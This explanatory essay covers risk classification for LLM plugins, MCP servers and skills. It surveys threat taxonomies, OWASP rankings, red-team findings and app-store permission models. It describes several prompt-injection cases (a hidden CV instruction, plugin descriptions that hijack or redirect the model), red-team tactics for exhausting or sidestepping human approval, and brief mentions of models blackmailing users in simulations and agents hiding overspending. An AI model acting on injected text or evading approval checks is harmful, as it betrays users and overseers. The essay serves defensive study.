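# Classifying the risks of tools and plugins used by language models

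## What plugins are and what a risk class is for

A large language model only produces text. To look up a fare, delete a file or send an email, it needs another program that reads the text and does the work. A tool is a function that the model can call to read data, compute something or change something outside the conversation. A plugin is any third-party package that gives a model tools or instructions. The people who write plugins are often unknown to both the user and the company that made the model, so whoever lists or runs plugins has to decide which tools may run freely, which need a person's consent and which to exclude. A risk class is a level or category that someone gives a tool or set of tools in order to attach such a rule to it.

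### A tool call, step by step

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its plugin programme in March 2023 with twelve third-party plugins, including one built by the travel site Kayak (OpenAI, *ChatGPT plugins*, 2023). Kayak's plugin consisted of two short files, which *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) reproduces in simplified form. The first file, the manifest, holds one name for people and one for the model, a description for each (Kayak used the same sentence for both, beginning "Search flights, stays & rental cars"), login details and the address of the second file. The second file, the API specification, lists the requests that Kayak's server accepts. One request, searchFlights, has a one-line summary and a description of its inputs. The inputs include the origin of the flight, with a note that Kayak will approximate it if the model leaves it out.

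Suppose a user has enabled the Kayak plugin and asks for a cheap flight to Lisbon in May. The host, meaning the application that runs the model (here ChatGPT), has already copied the plugin's description and list of operations into the context, the text from which the model works. The model matches the request to the description, picks searchFlights based on its summary, and writes the inputs in the required format. The host forwards them to Kayak's server, sometimes with details the user never typed, such as a country and state. Kayak's code runs there, where the host can't observe it, and sends back fares. The fares enter the context as more text, which the model reads before it answers. The user and the plugin interact directly only in a few steps, such as logging in.

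The cycle has changed little since. Most hosts now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. OpenAI's developer guide *MCP server* describes four steps that would fit the Kayak plugin just as well: discover the tools, select one and fill in its arguments, perform the operation, and continue the conversation with the result. A tool definition in the MCP specification still consists mainly of a name, a description and an input format. The specification adds that a human "should" always be able to refuse a call, but in a technical standard "should" marks a recommendation. The protocol also leaves interface design to each host, so a host that never asks for approval can still comply.

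The plugin's author writes the description that the model uses to choose a plugin, and the plugin's results enter the same context as the user's request. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model reads text in some content and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. The Record, a security news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve the candidate for interview. Developers have tried to train models to tell instructions from data, or to mark the data for them. The NCSC, Britain's national cyber security centre, objects that all such defences impose the distinction "on a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two". Crude hidden commands are also no longer typical. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly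 resemble social engineering, the kind of persuasion that works on people.

Tools make prompt injection more dangerous because they let a model act on the injected instructions, when otherwise it could only write something misleading. OpenAI knew this when it launched plugins in 2023. Its testers had already found that, without safeguards, plugins could inject prompts, send fraudulent emails and misuse the information they received.

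### From ChatGPT plugins to skills

The first ChatGPT plugins lasted little more than a year. In November 2023 OpenAI removed them from ChatGPT's home screen, as Gizmodo reported, and steered developers towards GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT. GPTs connect to outside services through "actions", which are structured much like the old plugins. Users could not install new plugins after 19 March 2024 and lost their existing plugin conversations on 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* now gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs and directs their makers to a new kind of plugin.

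These plugins and GPTs worked in only one company's product. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) explains that Anthropic, the maker of the assistant Claude, released MCP in November 2024 to replace such one-off connections. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the protocol to any compatible host, and it can run on the user's machine or a remote one. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement reports that by July 2026 developers were downloading the main MCP software kits nearly half a billion times a month. That figure measures interest among programmers and is weak evidence of how often models call the tools.

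Under the Model Context Protocol architecture, a server receives only the information it needs and cannot see into other servers. The host keeps the full conversation and handles the user's consent. Only the host can therefore see the whole session, meaning one run of an agent with all the tools and content available to it.

Skills came next. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced them in October, and Anthropic made the format an open standard in December. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. OpenAI uses the same format, with the MCP server supplying data and actions and the skill specifying when to call the tools and in what order. Malicious skills don't fit the usual description of prompt injection, in which an attacker passes off instructions as data. The attacker doesn't need that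 disguise, because a skill is useful only if the model follows its text.

Since August 2026, one package can hold both skills and MCP servers. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes the common format for these packages, on which GitHub worked with Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and others. The web-hosting company Vercel first proposed the format, and its *Introducing Agent Plugins* explains that the format deliberately leaves installation, distribution and policy to each host. The same plugin can therefore run under strict rules in one application and hardly any in another.

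People find plugins through a registry or marketplace, a public list with or without review. OpenAI began taking app submissions for review in December 2025 (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025) and replaced its app directory with a plugin directory in July 2026 (Timms, *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*, 2026). Claude's equivalent listed over 950 MCP servers that month (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*). A marketplace can also be a file that lists plugins, which companies that use ChatGPT can import from GitHub.

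### Three meanings of "risk taxonomy"

Writers on plugins use "risk taxonomy" to mean a list of dangers, a classification of tools, or a set of levels with rules attached. It is better to give each its own name.

A threat taxonomy is an ordered list of what can go wrong. Iqbal and colleagues made one for ChatGPT and checked it against 268 plugins. They grouped the attacks by the attacker's goal, then by who attacks whom. Each entry is an event, such as a plugin collecting more personal data than its function requires. Platform designers use the taxonomy to decide which attacks to deal with first.

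A property taxonomy sorts the tools themselves by what they are and can do. The US standards agency NIST published two examples in August 2025, after a workshop with some 140 experts. The first, in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, sorts tools by whether they let a model perceive, reason or act. The second is a grid that sorts them by whether they have read or write permission and whether their environment is trusted or untrusted. Kayak's flight search is a read-only tool. An agent that operates a whole computer has unrestricted write permission in an untrusted environment, but the grid doesn't include a rule on whether to allow such an agent.

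A risk class is a judgment about a tool's risk, and its purpose is to change what somebody does. The maintainers of MCP proposed a good test of whether a label does this in a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. They were considering new annotations, the labels a tool's author uses to declare how the tool behaves. One maintainer, Jonathan Hefner, said of a draft that he could not see how a host would act differently after reading it. The maintainers now ask first whether a proposed annotation would change any concrete action. If it would not, the label probably does not belong in the protocol. The same reasoning implies that two risk classes are one class if they carry the same rule.

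A workable scheme needs threats, tool properties and risk classes. The threats show which properties matter, the properties determine a tool's class, and the class determines which rule applies. A threat taxonomy alone cannot sort tools into classes, because many threats apply to almost every tool. For example, prompt injection can arrive through any tool that returns outside text, whether that text is an email or a restaurant review.

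### Likelihood, severity and the setting

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In the simplest version one multiplies the two for each way in which a tool can fail and adds up the results:

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

where pᵢ is the number of times a year one expects failure i and sᵢ is the size of the loss each time. The sum is convenient and can mislead. A mishap that costs $10 and happens a hundred times a year contributes 1,000 to it, and so does a loss of $100,000 that happens once a century, though a household could absorb the first and might not recover from the second. That is a reason to record severity separately. Attackers also make the likelihood hard to pin down, since anyone who finds an injection that works will use it again.

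Part of the severity comes from the tool. NIST's participants suggested asking how severe the possible harms are, whether the effects linger and whether anyone can reverse them. In the UK AI Security Institute study *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) cites cases in which agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and traces them to tools that allowed irreversible actions. According to Stein, how prone an agent is to misbehave depends on the underlying model, but its tools determine whether the misbehaviour does any damage.

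The rest depends on deployment, as NIST warns of any risk-based taxonomy. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a Python interpreter in 2023, it confined the interpreter to a sandbox, an isolated environment, and cut off its access to the internet. A faulty or malicious program could do little beyond damaging the user's uploaded files. If a model can instead run code on an employee's laptop, with the company's documents on the disk and an open network connection, the MCP maintainers judge that a single injected instruction is enough to send private data out.

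Likelihood likewise depends on which other tools the agent can use. The maintainers give the example of a tool that searches a user's email, which they won't call safe or dangerous until they know what else is available to the agent. In one demonstration they cite, researchers put malicious text in the description of a Google Calendar event and combined a calendar server with a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The calendar server alone could have passed the text to the model, but it could not have run the code.

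Any class in a catalogue is therefore provisional, because whoever assigns it has to assume some setting. The cautious course is to assume a risky setting and let a host relax the class when its own setting is known to be safer.

### Who uses the classes, and for what decision

A plugin's author decides which tools to offer and how to divide them. If one tool both searches and deletes messages, a host that requires consent for deletions must also interrupt searches to ask for it, so the author has a reason to split the tool in two. Authors don't know which other plugins will run alongside theirs, so they can apply only criteria that they can check from their own code.

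A marketplace decides whether to list a plugin and how closely to examine it first. Three classes may be enough for that: list it, review it further, or refuse it. Existing badges may not indicate a plugin's risk. OpenAI awards its Verified badge for quality, reliability and usefulness, and does not assess whether the plugin is low risk. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* cautions that the badge does not replace an organisation's own privacy and security review.

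The developer of a host faces the decision most often, since the host must run, query or block each call. Each tool needs its own class here, because one plugin may contain both a harmless search and a bank transfer. Companies that deploy a host make a coarser choice beforehand. GitHub lets its business customers block particular plugins, restrict installation to approved marketplaces and allow MCP servers by address, command or name. In effect, this scheme has two classes and assigns them by the plugin's identity, so its abilities matter only if an administrator has looked into them. Not all host developers want more detail either. The MCP maintainers find that builders of autonomous agents regard confirmation prompts as friction and prefer sandboxes, while large organisations ask for a richer set of labels than the protocol has.

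Evaluators, who test how models behave, must choose which tools to give a model and which of its mistakes to count as serious. They need finer distinctions than a host does. If a test has one class for "sends a message", a model that writes to the wrong colleague gets the same score as one that posts a customer list in public. According to NIST, shared categories would also let outside researchers report flaws and incidents in terms that developers recognise.

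A regulator can rarely control an individual call and mostly needs to know which tools to examine. Stein sorted 177,436 public tools, and a trial with Britain's financial authorities used the method to track tools that carry out transactions. With that many tools, a program has to assign the risk classes from public descriptions, so the criteria can't depend on what else was running in a session.

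NIST's workshop left each of these groups free to build a taxonomy for its own needs. If they want to use one another's findings, their narrower classes will have to fit inside the broader ones. An evaluator might separate payments to known payees from payments to new ones, a host might ask for consent to both, and a regulator might count both simply as payments. The host and the regulator could then use the evaluator's test results on new payees, which they couldn't do if each of the three defined payments differently.

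## List what can go wrong between user, model and plugin

In security engineering, threat modelling means listing what can go wrong in a system. Iqbal and colleagues did this for ChatGPT's plugins within months of the plugins' launch. They also recorded their method, so others can repeat it for MCP servers or skills.

### From three parties to sixteen goals

The researchers began with what each party can do. A plugin's developer can change the code at any time, since it runs on the developer's own server. The platform (ChatGPT, taken as model and host together) reviews plugins and controls which one receives a request. Users install plugins and act on the results. The researchers assumed that the three parties don't trust each other and that an outsider might take over any of them. An honest developer with a poorly protected server can therefore appear on the list as an attacker.

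Next they collected attacks that earlier researchers had found on the web, on phones and in smart homes, and kept those that the three parties could carry out. For example, some phone apps request more permissions than they need. Similarly, a plugin's specification can require the user's whole query when a few keywords would be enough.

The researchers also built attack trees to find new attacks. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at its root and branches into ways of reaching it. If the goal is to take over a user's account with another service, the branches are a fake login page, misuse of access the user has granted, a link to a fraudulent site, and a plugin that poses as a different one. The researchers paid particular attention to problems that ordinary language could cause. Because ChatGPT chose plugins by their descriptions, a developer could word a description to attract requests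 meant for another developer's plugin.

The taxonomy lists sixteen attacker goals across three pairs of parties: plugin and user, plugin and platform, and plugin and plugin. Either party in a pair can attack the other. For example, a user can flood a plugin with requests, and a platform can keep for itself a query that the user intended for a plugin. The taxonomy is organized by goal, so some attack methods appear more than once. A copied plugin, for instance, can steal passwords or take another plugin's customers. Platform designers can use this repetition to find where one repair would help against several attacks.

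### What 268 plugins were able to do

The researchers then tested the list against the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023. They downloaded each plugin's manifest, specification and privacy policy, noted what it offered and what data it collected, and checked whether any attack on the list might apply. When one seemed to, they installed the plugin and tried the function in ChatGPT. They revised the list whenever they found an attack they had missed or learned that a supposed attack was infeasible. The work continued until the end of July and also covered a few later plugins.

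| Parties | Attacker's goal | Plugins with the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Manipulate users | 37 |
| Plugin and user | Harvest user data | 35 |
| Plugin and user | Take over a user's account | 27 |
| Plugin and user | Take over a user's machine | 2 |
| Plugin and user | Refuse service to users | 2 |
| Plugin and user | Overload a plugin with requests | 1 |
| Plugin and platform | Take over the platform or a session | 6 |
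| Plugin and platform | Divert requests meant for a plugin | 1 |
| Plugin and platform | Pollute the model's training data | 1 |
| Plugin and plugin | Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
| Plugin and plugin | Capture another plugin's requests | 12 |
| Plugin and plugin | Influence requests to another plugin | 2 |

There is no count for the other four goals. One plugin may count towards several goals, so adding the figures together does not give the number of risky plugins. About one plugin in seven could manipulate its users, for example by showing only the offers that earn it the most.

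Two plugins, AutoInfra1 and ChatSSHPlug, let ChatGPT manage a user's servers over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login. AutoInfra1 told users to add its key to the server's list of accepted keys and then give it the server's address. ChatSSHPlug asked for the password or private key. Either developer, or anyone who broke into the developer's systems, could then have logged in and taken over the server. Plugins that manage servers need some form of access, but the researchers wanted platforms to support safer ways of granting it, such as OAuth, which lets a user authorise a service without sharing a password.

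The store also listed a plugin called Upskillr twice, with identical code, from two developers. One was upskillr.ai, whose website matched the plugin's functions. The other was bestviewsreviews.com, whose copy did not respond when the researchers tried it, so they could not tell whether it was meant to cause harm. A user who picked the wrong copy would still have sent data to a company they had not intended to deal with.

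AMZPRO, a plugin that helped people write product descriptions for Amazon, instructed ChatGPT always to reply in English. The researchers enabled it without using it and typed a request in Urdu. ChatGPT normally answers in the language of the question, but it replied in English and continued to for the rest of the session. The instruction was harmless enough, but a hostile developer could have used the same field to ask for the user's conversation history. A host also can't judge a plugin's influence by counting how often the model calls it, since AMZPRO changed ChatGPT's replies without being used.

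Expedia's description of its plugin instructed ChatGPT to always use it for "ANY user's travel-related queries". The researchers enabled it alongside two competitors, Trip.com and Klook, and asked about travel. ChatGPT sent the requests to Expedia without asking which service they preferred. Expedia is a well-known company and did this openly, so an app store that checked only the developer's identity would have had no reason to object.

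These counts do not measure malice. Iqbal and colleagues did not attack anyone, and they note that a risky capability may come from a bug, careless privacy practice, a loosely worded interface or the platform's lack of a safer option. PDF Exporter, for example, had to receive users' conversations to turn them into PDF files, and in the researchers' test these included login details. According to its privacy policy, it did not collect or store personal information, but outsiders could not check this. A plugin with an innocent specification could also have misused data on its own server without the researchers noticing. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how many developers misbehaved. They are more useful for setting risk classes, because that has to be done before any misconduct has come to light.

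The researchers told OpenAI of their findings before publishing. OpenAI thanked them and replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers answered that the issues put users and plugins at risk as well as the platform, and that OpenAI should take them seriously. The two sides were partly discussing different risks, since the largest counts all concern harm to users. At least one plugin's developer had also reported its problem to OpenAI, because only OpenAI could fix it, but by the researchers' account OpenAI did not. A taxonomy that names the pair of parties makes this kind of dispute easier to see, because the party that suffers the harm is often not the one that can prevent it.

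### Goals, remedies, experience and ranks

Grouping by the attacker's goal remains common in larger lists. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, divide 19 objectives into 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, and add 25 categories of harmful content. One objective is to compromise communication, which covers tampering with tool calls and impersonating a user or another agent. A bank that worries most about this can test its systems against everything listed under that objective. The arrangement suits red teams, the specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, better than it suits defenders, who rarely know what an attacker is after. The line of text that makes an agent leak a file could as easily make it send money. Chang and colleagues concede that one technique often serves several objectives,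 although they list it under only one.

Defenders may prefer to sort threats by remedy. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, went through the MCP specification layer by layer and asked what an adversary could "control, inject, forge, or exhaust" at each. They compared the candidates with existing security lists, merged those that shared a cause, and dropped any that nobody had yet carried out, whether in a laboratory or in real use. Thirty-eight threats remained, and the authors put them in five groups according to what a defender would have to build:

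- For deceptive tool names and descriptions, a check that cleans the text before the model reads it.
- For instructions hidden in files and web pages, a host that isolates outside content.
- For impostor servers and tools that change after approval, cryptographic signatures (with ordinary secure coding for flaws in the server's own software).
- For excessive permissions and manipulated goals, rules that the system enforces while the agent runs.
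- For data leaks and runaway costs, monitoring of data flows and limits on use.

This separates cases that a goal-based list would combine. An attacker might use prompt injection in either a tool description or a web page to steal the same file. But a marketplace can inspect the description before anyone installs the tool, whereas the web page reaches the model only when the agent opens it. The groups sometimes overlap. Shen and colleagues have an entry for outside content with embedded instructions in the group on descriptions, and an almost identical one in the group on isolation. It would be better to let an entry have more than one remedy than to force a choice.

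Sorting threats by remedy also shows which defences nobody has built. Shen and colleagues compared five security tools with their list of 38 threats and found that together the tools covered at most 18. Actual coverage may be lower, because their lists of threats for each tool contain only ten different threats in total. None of the five covered instructions hidden in the data that a tool returns, or the fatigue that leads people to approve requests without reading them.

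Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* explains that the company's AI Red Team first drew up its list in April 2025 using failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which analysts ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. That version relied heavily on interviews and forecasts. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven categories in June 2026, after the team had spent a year attacking deployed agents. Two concern plugins directly. One is the compromise of registries, MCP servers and other outside components; malware had already appeared in a skills marketplace. The other is abuse of the plugin protocols themselves, as when a malicious server overrides the behaviour of a trusted one. The remaining five are redirected goals, agents that overstate their permissions to other agents, images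 containing instructions that people can't see, misleading material planted early in a long session, and disclosure of how the system works.

The year of testing also showed that some failures security specialists already knew about are more serious in agents. When a chatbot reveals its hidden instructions, the damage is mostly to its maker's reputation. With agents, many of the red team's most harmful attacks depended on first learning the names of tools or the rules for human approval, which it could often get just by asking. The red team exploited human approval most consistently, either by wearing reviewers down with repeated requests or by dividing a harmful action into steps that each seemed too minor to need review. In several cases, once someone had started the agent, the attack ran to completion without further human involvement.

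This is good evidence of what skilled attackers can achieve, but weaker evidence of how often users are harmed, because Microsoft describes frequencies as "high" or "very high" without giving the number of attempts or systems involved. Red teams also tend to find attacks because they are looking for them, and all seven additions are either attacks or aids to an attack. Microsoft recommends the taxonomy as "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". For each category, a system's builders should ask whether the failure could happen in their system, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it.

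Most development teams have less time than that. OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks the risks for them in separate top-ten lists for language-model applications, agents, MCP and skills. The MCP list is still a trial version on OWASP's project page, while the skills list reached version 1.0 in August 2026, according to the security company Adversa AI. The lists overlap heavily. Prompt injection has its own entry in the application and MCP lists, and appears in the agent list as the hijacking of an agent's goal.

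Until this year the ranking for language-model applications rested on practitioners' judgment. For the edition that OWASP (2026) published in August, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The security company ReversingLabs, which interviewed the project's founder, reports that the vote counted for three quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter:

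score = ¾ × vote + ¼ × incidents

If both measures run from 0 to 1, a risk with a vote of 1 and no recorded incidents scores 0.75. A risk with a vote of 0.6 and the worst incident record ranks lower, at 0.70. OWASP chose these weights so that one noisy year of data could not override the practitioners' collective view.

Prompt injection came first again because of the weights. On incidents alone it would not have made the top ten, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes. OWASP says few clean cases reach a public database because teams work hard to prevent injection. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare. Microsoft's red team offers some independent support for the voters, since it found injection through outside content to be its most reliable way in. Excessive agency, which means giving a model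 more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires, rose from sixth place to third. This entry is the most relevant to classifying tools because the remedy is to give the model fewer and narrower tools.

A ranking helps a team decide what to fix first. It can't show whether a risk has grown or shrunk, because an entry falls whenever others overtake it. Like other threat taxonomies, it also can't sort tools by risk, because the same top ten applies to a weather lookup and a bank transfer.

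### Harm without an attacker

Shen and colleagues asked what an adversary could do at every layer, so their list could include a mistake only if an attacker might exploit it. Iqbal and colleagues' taxonomy also had no category for errors, which made one of their findings hard to classify. When they asked ChatGPT for shoes with two shopping plugins enabled, Uniket and Tira, it returned the same products from both. The links to Tira's site led nowhere, and Tira, a beauty retailer, very likely sold no shoes. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT had probably invented Tira's answer. They therefore filed the case under platforms hijacking requests meant for plugins, with ChatGPT as the adversary.

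Misinformation ranks among the leading risks in OWASP's incident data, although practitioners ranked it low when they voted. It matters more once a model has tools, because a confident wrong answer can go straight into the next program without a person reading it. OWASP's list for agents goes further than its other lists. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, its entry on tool misuse includes misuse that results from ambiguous requests or excessive permissions. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) also describes cascading failures, in which a false signal spreads through automated systems, and rogue agents, which conceal what they do or pursue their own aims.

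Stein sorts the risks of agents into misuse, mistakes, misalignment and structural risks, which gives a simple way to check a list for such omissions. Nearly every risk in an attacker-centred taxonomy is misuse. Mistakes involve no ill will, as when an agent deletes a live database. Misalignment means the model pursues something its user did not want. In simulations, for example, models have blackmailed their users. Structural risks come from many agents acting at once. If thousands of financial agents withdrew deposits in response to the same news, they could cause a bank run even though each withdrawal was legitimate. Many agents also run on the same few models, so a single faulty update could make them fail together.

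The evidence for the four is uneven. Criminals have already manipulated agents into handing over cryptocurrency, and agents in ordinary use have destroyed data by mistake. The blackmail happened only in simulations, and Stein describes structural risks as mostly theoretical. Shen and colleagues drop any risk that nobody has demonstrated, a rule that would remove the bank run. This keeps speculation out, but it also excludes large, rare failures until somebody has produced one. Marking each entry as observed, demonstrated in a test or conjectured would keep the bank run on the list while showing that the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for a deleted database.

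The cause of a failure also affects which precautions will work. Suppose an agent has a tool that buys non-refundable flights. An attacker might hide an instruction in a hotel review that makes the agent buy a ticket. A user might ask for "the Friday flight" and get the wrong Friday. A model told to secure a seat might exceed the budget without reporting it. Or thousands of agents might respond to the same fare cut and buy all the seats within seconds. A filter for hostile text would help only with the hotel review. If the host showed the date and price and waited for the user's consent, the user could catch the attacker's purchase, the wrong Friday and the overspending. This confirmation step would do little about the rush for seats, because every buyer wanted the ticket. Only the airline, or someone else who could see all the purchases, could slow the rush.

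## Decide what to copy from app stores and what to leave

Iqbal and colleagues took many of the attacks in their taxonomy from research on phones, on which people have installed software written by strangers since 2008. App stores are therefore an obvious model for sorting plugins. They divide what software can do into levels, attach a rule to each level, review apps before listing them and remove those that prove harmful. Researchers have had more than a decade to measure how well these steps work. Some steps work well enough to copy, but others depend on facts about apps that aren't true of plugins.

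### How Android sorts what apps can do

Android treats every app as possibly faulty or malicious. Each app runs in a sandbox under its own user ID and by default can reach only its own files. For anything else, such as the camera or the contact list, the app needs a permission. Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, counted 134 permissions in Android 2.2, at three levels:

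- Normal permissions cover actions that could annoy users without harming them, such as changing the wallpaper.
- Dangerous permissions cover actions that spend money or gather private information, such as sending text messages or reading the contact list.
- Signature permissions cover the most powerful actions, such as deleting other apps. In practice only software that came with the phone could get them, because Android checked for the manufacturer's cryptographic signature.

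These levels are full risk classes because each one changes what the phone does. Android Developers' *Permissions on Android* describes the current system. The phone grants normal permissions at installation without a prompt, asks the user about dangerous ones while the app is running, and grants signature permissions only if the signatures match. A later type, special permissions, protects a few especially powerful operations, such as drawing over other apps. Users can turn many special permissions on or off in the phone's settings.

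Google rates each permission but not the app itself. A torch app and a banking app that both request the camera trigger the same prompt, and the user has to judge whether the request makes sense. Google sets the level of each permission, the developer lists the permissions an app needs, and the operating system refuses any protected action that the list doesn't cover. A developer gains nothing by leaving the camera off the list, because the app then couldn't take pictures. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur, 2026) describes this as consent by several parties, in which an action should go ahead only if the user, the developer and the platform all agree.

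### What studies of apps found

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. To learn whether app developers followed this principle, Felt and colleagues first tested which permission each Android function needed. They found 1,259 functions that needed a permission, while Google's documentation listed permissions for 78. They then built a program, Stowaway, to compare the permissions an app requested with those needed by the functions it used. About a third of 940 apps requested more than they needed. When the researchers checked 40 of the apps by hand, 3 of Stowaway's 42 warnings were wrong, so errors in the program explain little of the result.

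Most of these developers seem to have been confused rather than greedy. Among the overprivileged apps that Stowaway could analyse fully, 56% had a single unnecessary permission and 94% had four or fewer. Many developers requested the camera permission when their app only opened the phone's camera app, which already had that permission. Others copied bad advice from message boards or forgot to remove a permission they had used in testing. The store's rules may have made things worse, because an app that requested a new permission lost its automatic updates, which gave developers a reason to ask for everything at the start. A plugin marketplace that penalised every change of risk class would create the same incentive.

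Permissions were also meant to inform users, who at that time saw the whole list just before installation and could either accept all of it or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the laboratory participants, 42% did not know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the online respondents correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. The researchers themselves made a mistake on the question about the camera. They learned afterwards that any app could view or edit the photo library without a permission, so the answers they had treated as wrong were right.

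However, a fifth of the laboratory participants knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well, and a fifth could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues hoped that such people could protect others by writing reviews. Attentive plugin users could do the same, but only against harms they can see, and they would not notice a plugin quietly copying data to its developer's server.

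Google later changed when users grant permissions. Since Android 6.0, apps have had to request dangerous permissions while running, according to the Android Open Source Project. Users could also refuse one permission and keep the app, or withdraw a permission later. In November 2016, about a year after the release, only 24.3% of Android users had version 6.0 or later, according to *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017). Requesting a permission while the app is running lets the user see the reason for the request. Android Developers recommends that an app that sends voice messages request microphone access only after the user has pressed the button to send one.

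However, the phone normally asked only the first time, and research had already shown the weakness of asking once. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified phones for a week and recorded apps using permissions 27 million times. In three quarters of those cases, the user had no sign that the app was running, and in 60% the screen was off. Apps obtained sensitive data, mostly locations and text messages, about 5,100 times a day for each person, or once every 17 seconds, which is too often for anyone to answer a prompt each time. But a single prompt isn't enough either, because someone who shares a location while looking at a map may not expect the app to keep collecting it overnight.

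The researchers also showed participants screenshots from their own week and told them what an app had been accessing at that moment. Participants said they would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests. In just over half of those cases, they thought the data had nothing to do with what the app was for. They decided this in a laboratory with time to think, so the figure probably overstates how often they would refuse in the middle of a task. The result still shows that the same permission can be acceptable in one situation and unwelcome in another.

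Google has since made consent narrower. Solanki and colleagues list permissions that apply only while the app is in use, permissions for a single occasion, and an automatic reset for apps that the user hasn't opened for months. Google kept the division into normal and dangerous permissions but changed how long consent lasts and when it applies. A plugin scheme has to settle both for each class.

Store review developed separately. In 2012 Google did not review Android apps at all, according to Felt and colleagues, while Apple vetted apps for the iPhone before listing them. By 2019 Google's store, Google Play, was safer than the alternatives. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020) drew on a security company's records of 7.9 million apps on 12 million devices over four months. Google Play accounted for 87% of all installations and 67% of the unwanted ones, a category that includes malware and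 lesser nuisances. Every other route together, including rival stores, web downloads and software that came with the phone, accounted for the remaining 13% and 33%. An installation by one of those routes was therefore about 3.3 times as likely to be unwanted:

(33 ÷ 13) ÷ (67 ÷ 87) ≈ 3.3

Review may not explain all of the benefit, since people who download apps from obscure websites may also choose riskier apps. Review also didn't protect everyone, as between 10% and 24% of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app. Solanki and colleagues cite a study in which harmful apps stayed on Google Play for 77 days on average, compared with 34 days in other stores. This doesn't necessarily mean Google was slower to act, because the harmful apps that pass a stricter review are likely to be the hardest to spot.

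Review on this scale takes a lot of resources. Google's *Keeping Google Play & Android app ecosystems safe in 2025* (2026) reports that the company runs more than 10,000 checks on every app and checks apps again after publication. In 2025 it blocked over 1.75 million apps that broke its rules, banned more than 80,000 developer accounts and prevented 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data. Google doesn't say how many harmful apps got through, so these totals don't measure how effective the review is. But given the amount of work involved, a plugin marketplace with a handful of reviewers won't get the same protection by adopting the same policies.

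### What carries over to plugins

As with apps, almost anyone can write a plugin, and most people who install one can't inspect it. ChatGPT's 2023 store already had lookalike plugins and plugins that collected more data than they seemed to need, and both problems had appeared in app stores before. Comparing a new plugin's name with existing ones and asking why it needs each piece of data is as useful as doing the same for an app.

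Iqbal and colleagues argue that platforms can borrow many defences from phones and browsers. They suggest that the platform should host a plugin's code so that it can review every change. This suits skills, and MCP servers that do their work on the user's own machine. It would achieve less for a plugin like Kayak's, because the fares and bookings would still be on Kayak's computers.

Iqbal and colleagues also recommend a permission model like the one on phones. A host could, for example, give a plugin the user's city and withhold the rest of the conversation. They note that people may want to share something sensitive in one context but not in another, a difficulty that Wijesekera and colleagues had measured on phones, so consent in one context must not carry over to another.

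The last suggestion is to isolate plugins from one another. In the ChatGPT of 2023, all of a user's enabled plugins shared one conversation, so one plugin could be exposed to information the user had given another. Iqbal and colleagues propose running each plugin in its own sandbox and defining how information passes between them, as browsers do for websites. Isolation makes it harder to combine plugins, which is often useful. For example, a hotel plugin needs the dates that a flight plugin has found, but it needs nothing else, so a host could pass on the dates and discard any other text.

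Checking for least privilege also carries over from app stores, but searching a server's code can miss risks in languages the search tool cannot analyse. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a program that searches a server's code and tool descriptions for signs of risky abilities, such as running commands or writing files. The program can also run the server in a sandbox and record what it does. In a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the search flagged both of those written in Python but none of the seven in JavaScript, which it cannot yet analyse. Running the servers flagged all nine.

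The test included no harmless servers, so it can't show how often the program raises false alarms. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same score, although their flaws ranged from outdated components to a name that imitated another. On a separate benchmark of tools with malicious descriptions, 92.3% of the program's ratings were "low". A score based on abilities tends to miss a tool that can do little itself but carries text that misdirects the model.

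Stowaway's task was easier in one respect, because it could compare the permissions an app requested with the ones the app used. Huang and colleagues can find out what a server is able to do, but MCP has no such list of permissions to check this against, so a person still has to decide whether a note-taking plugin has any reason to run commands.

### Where the comparison breaks down

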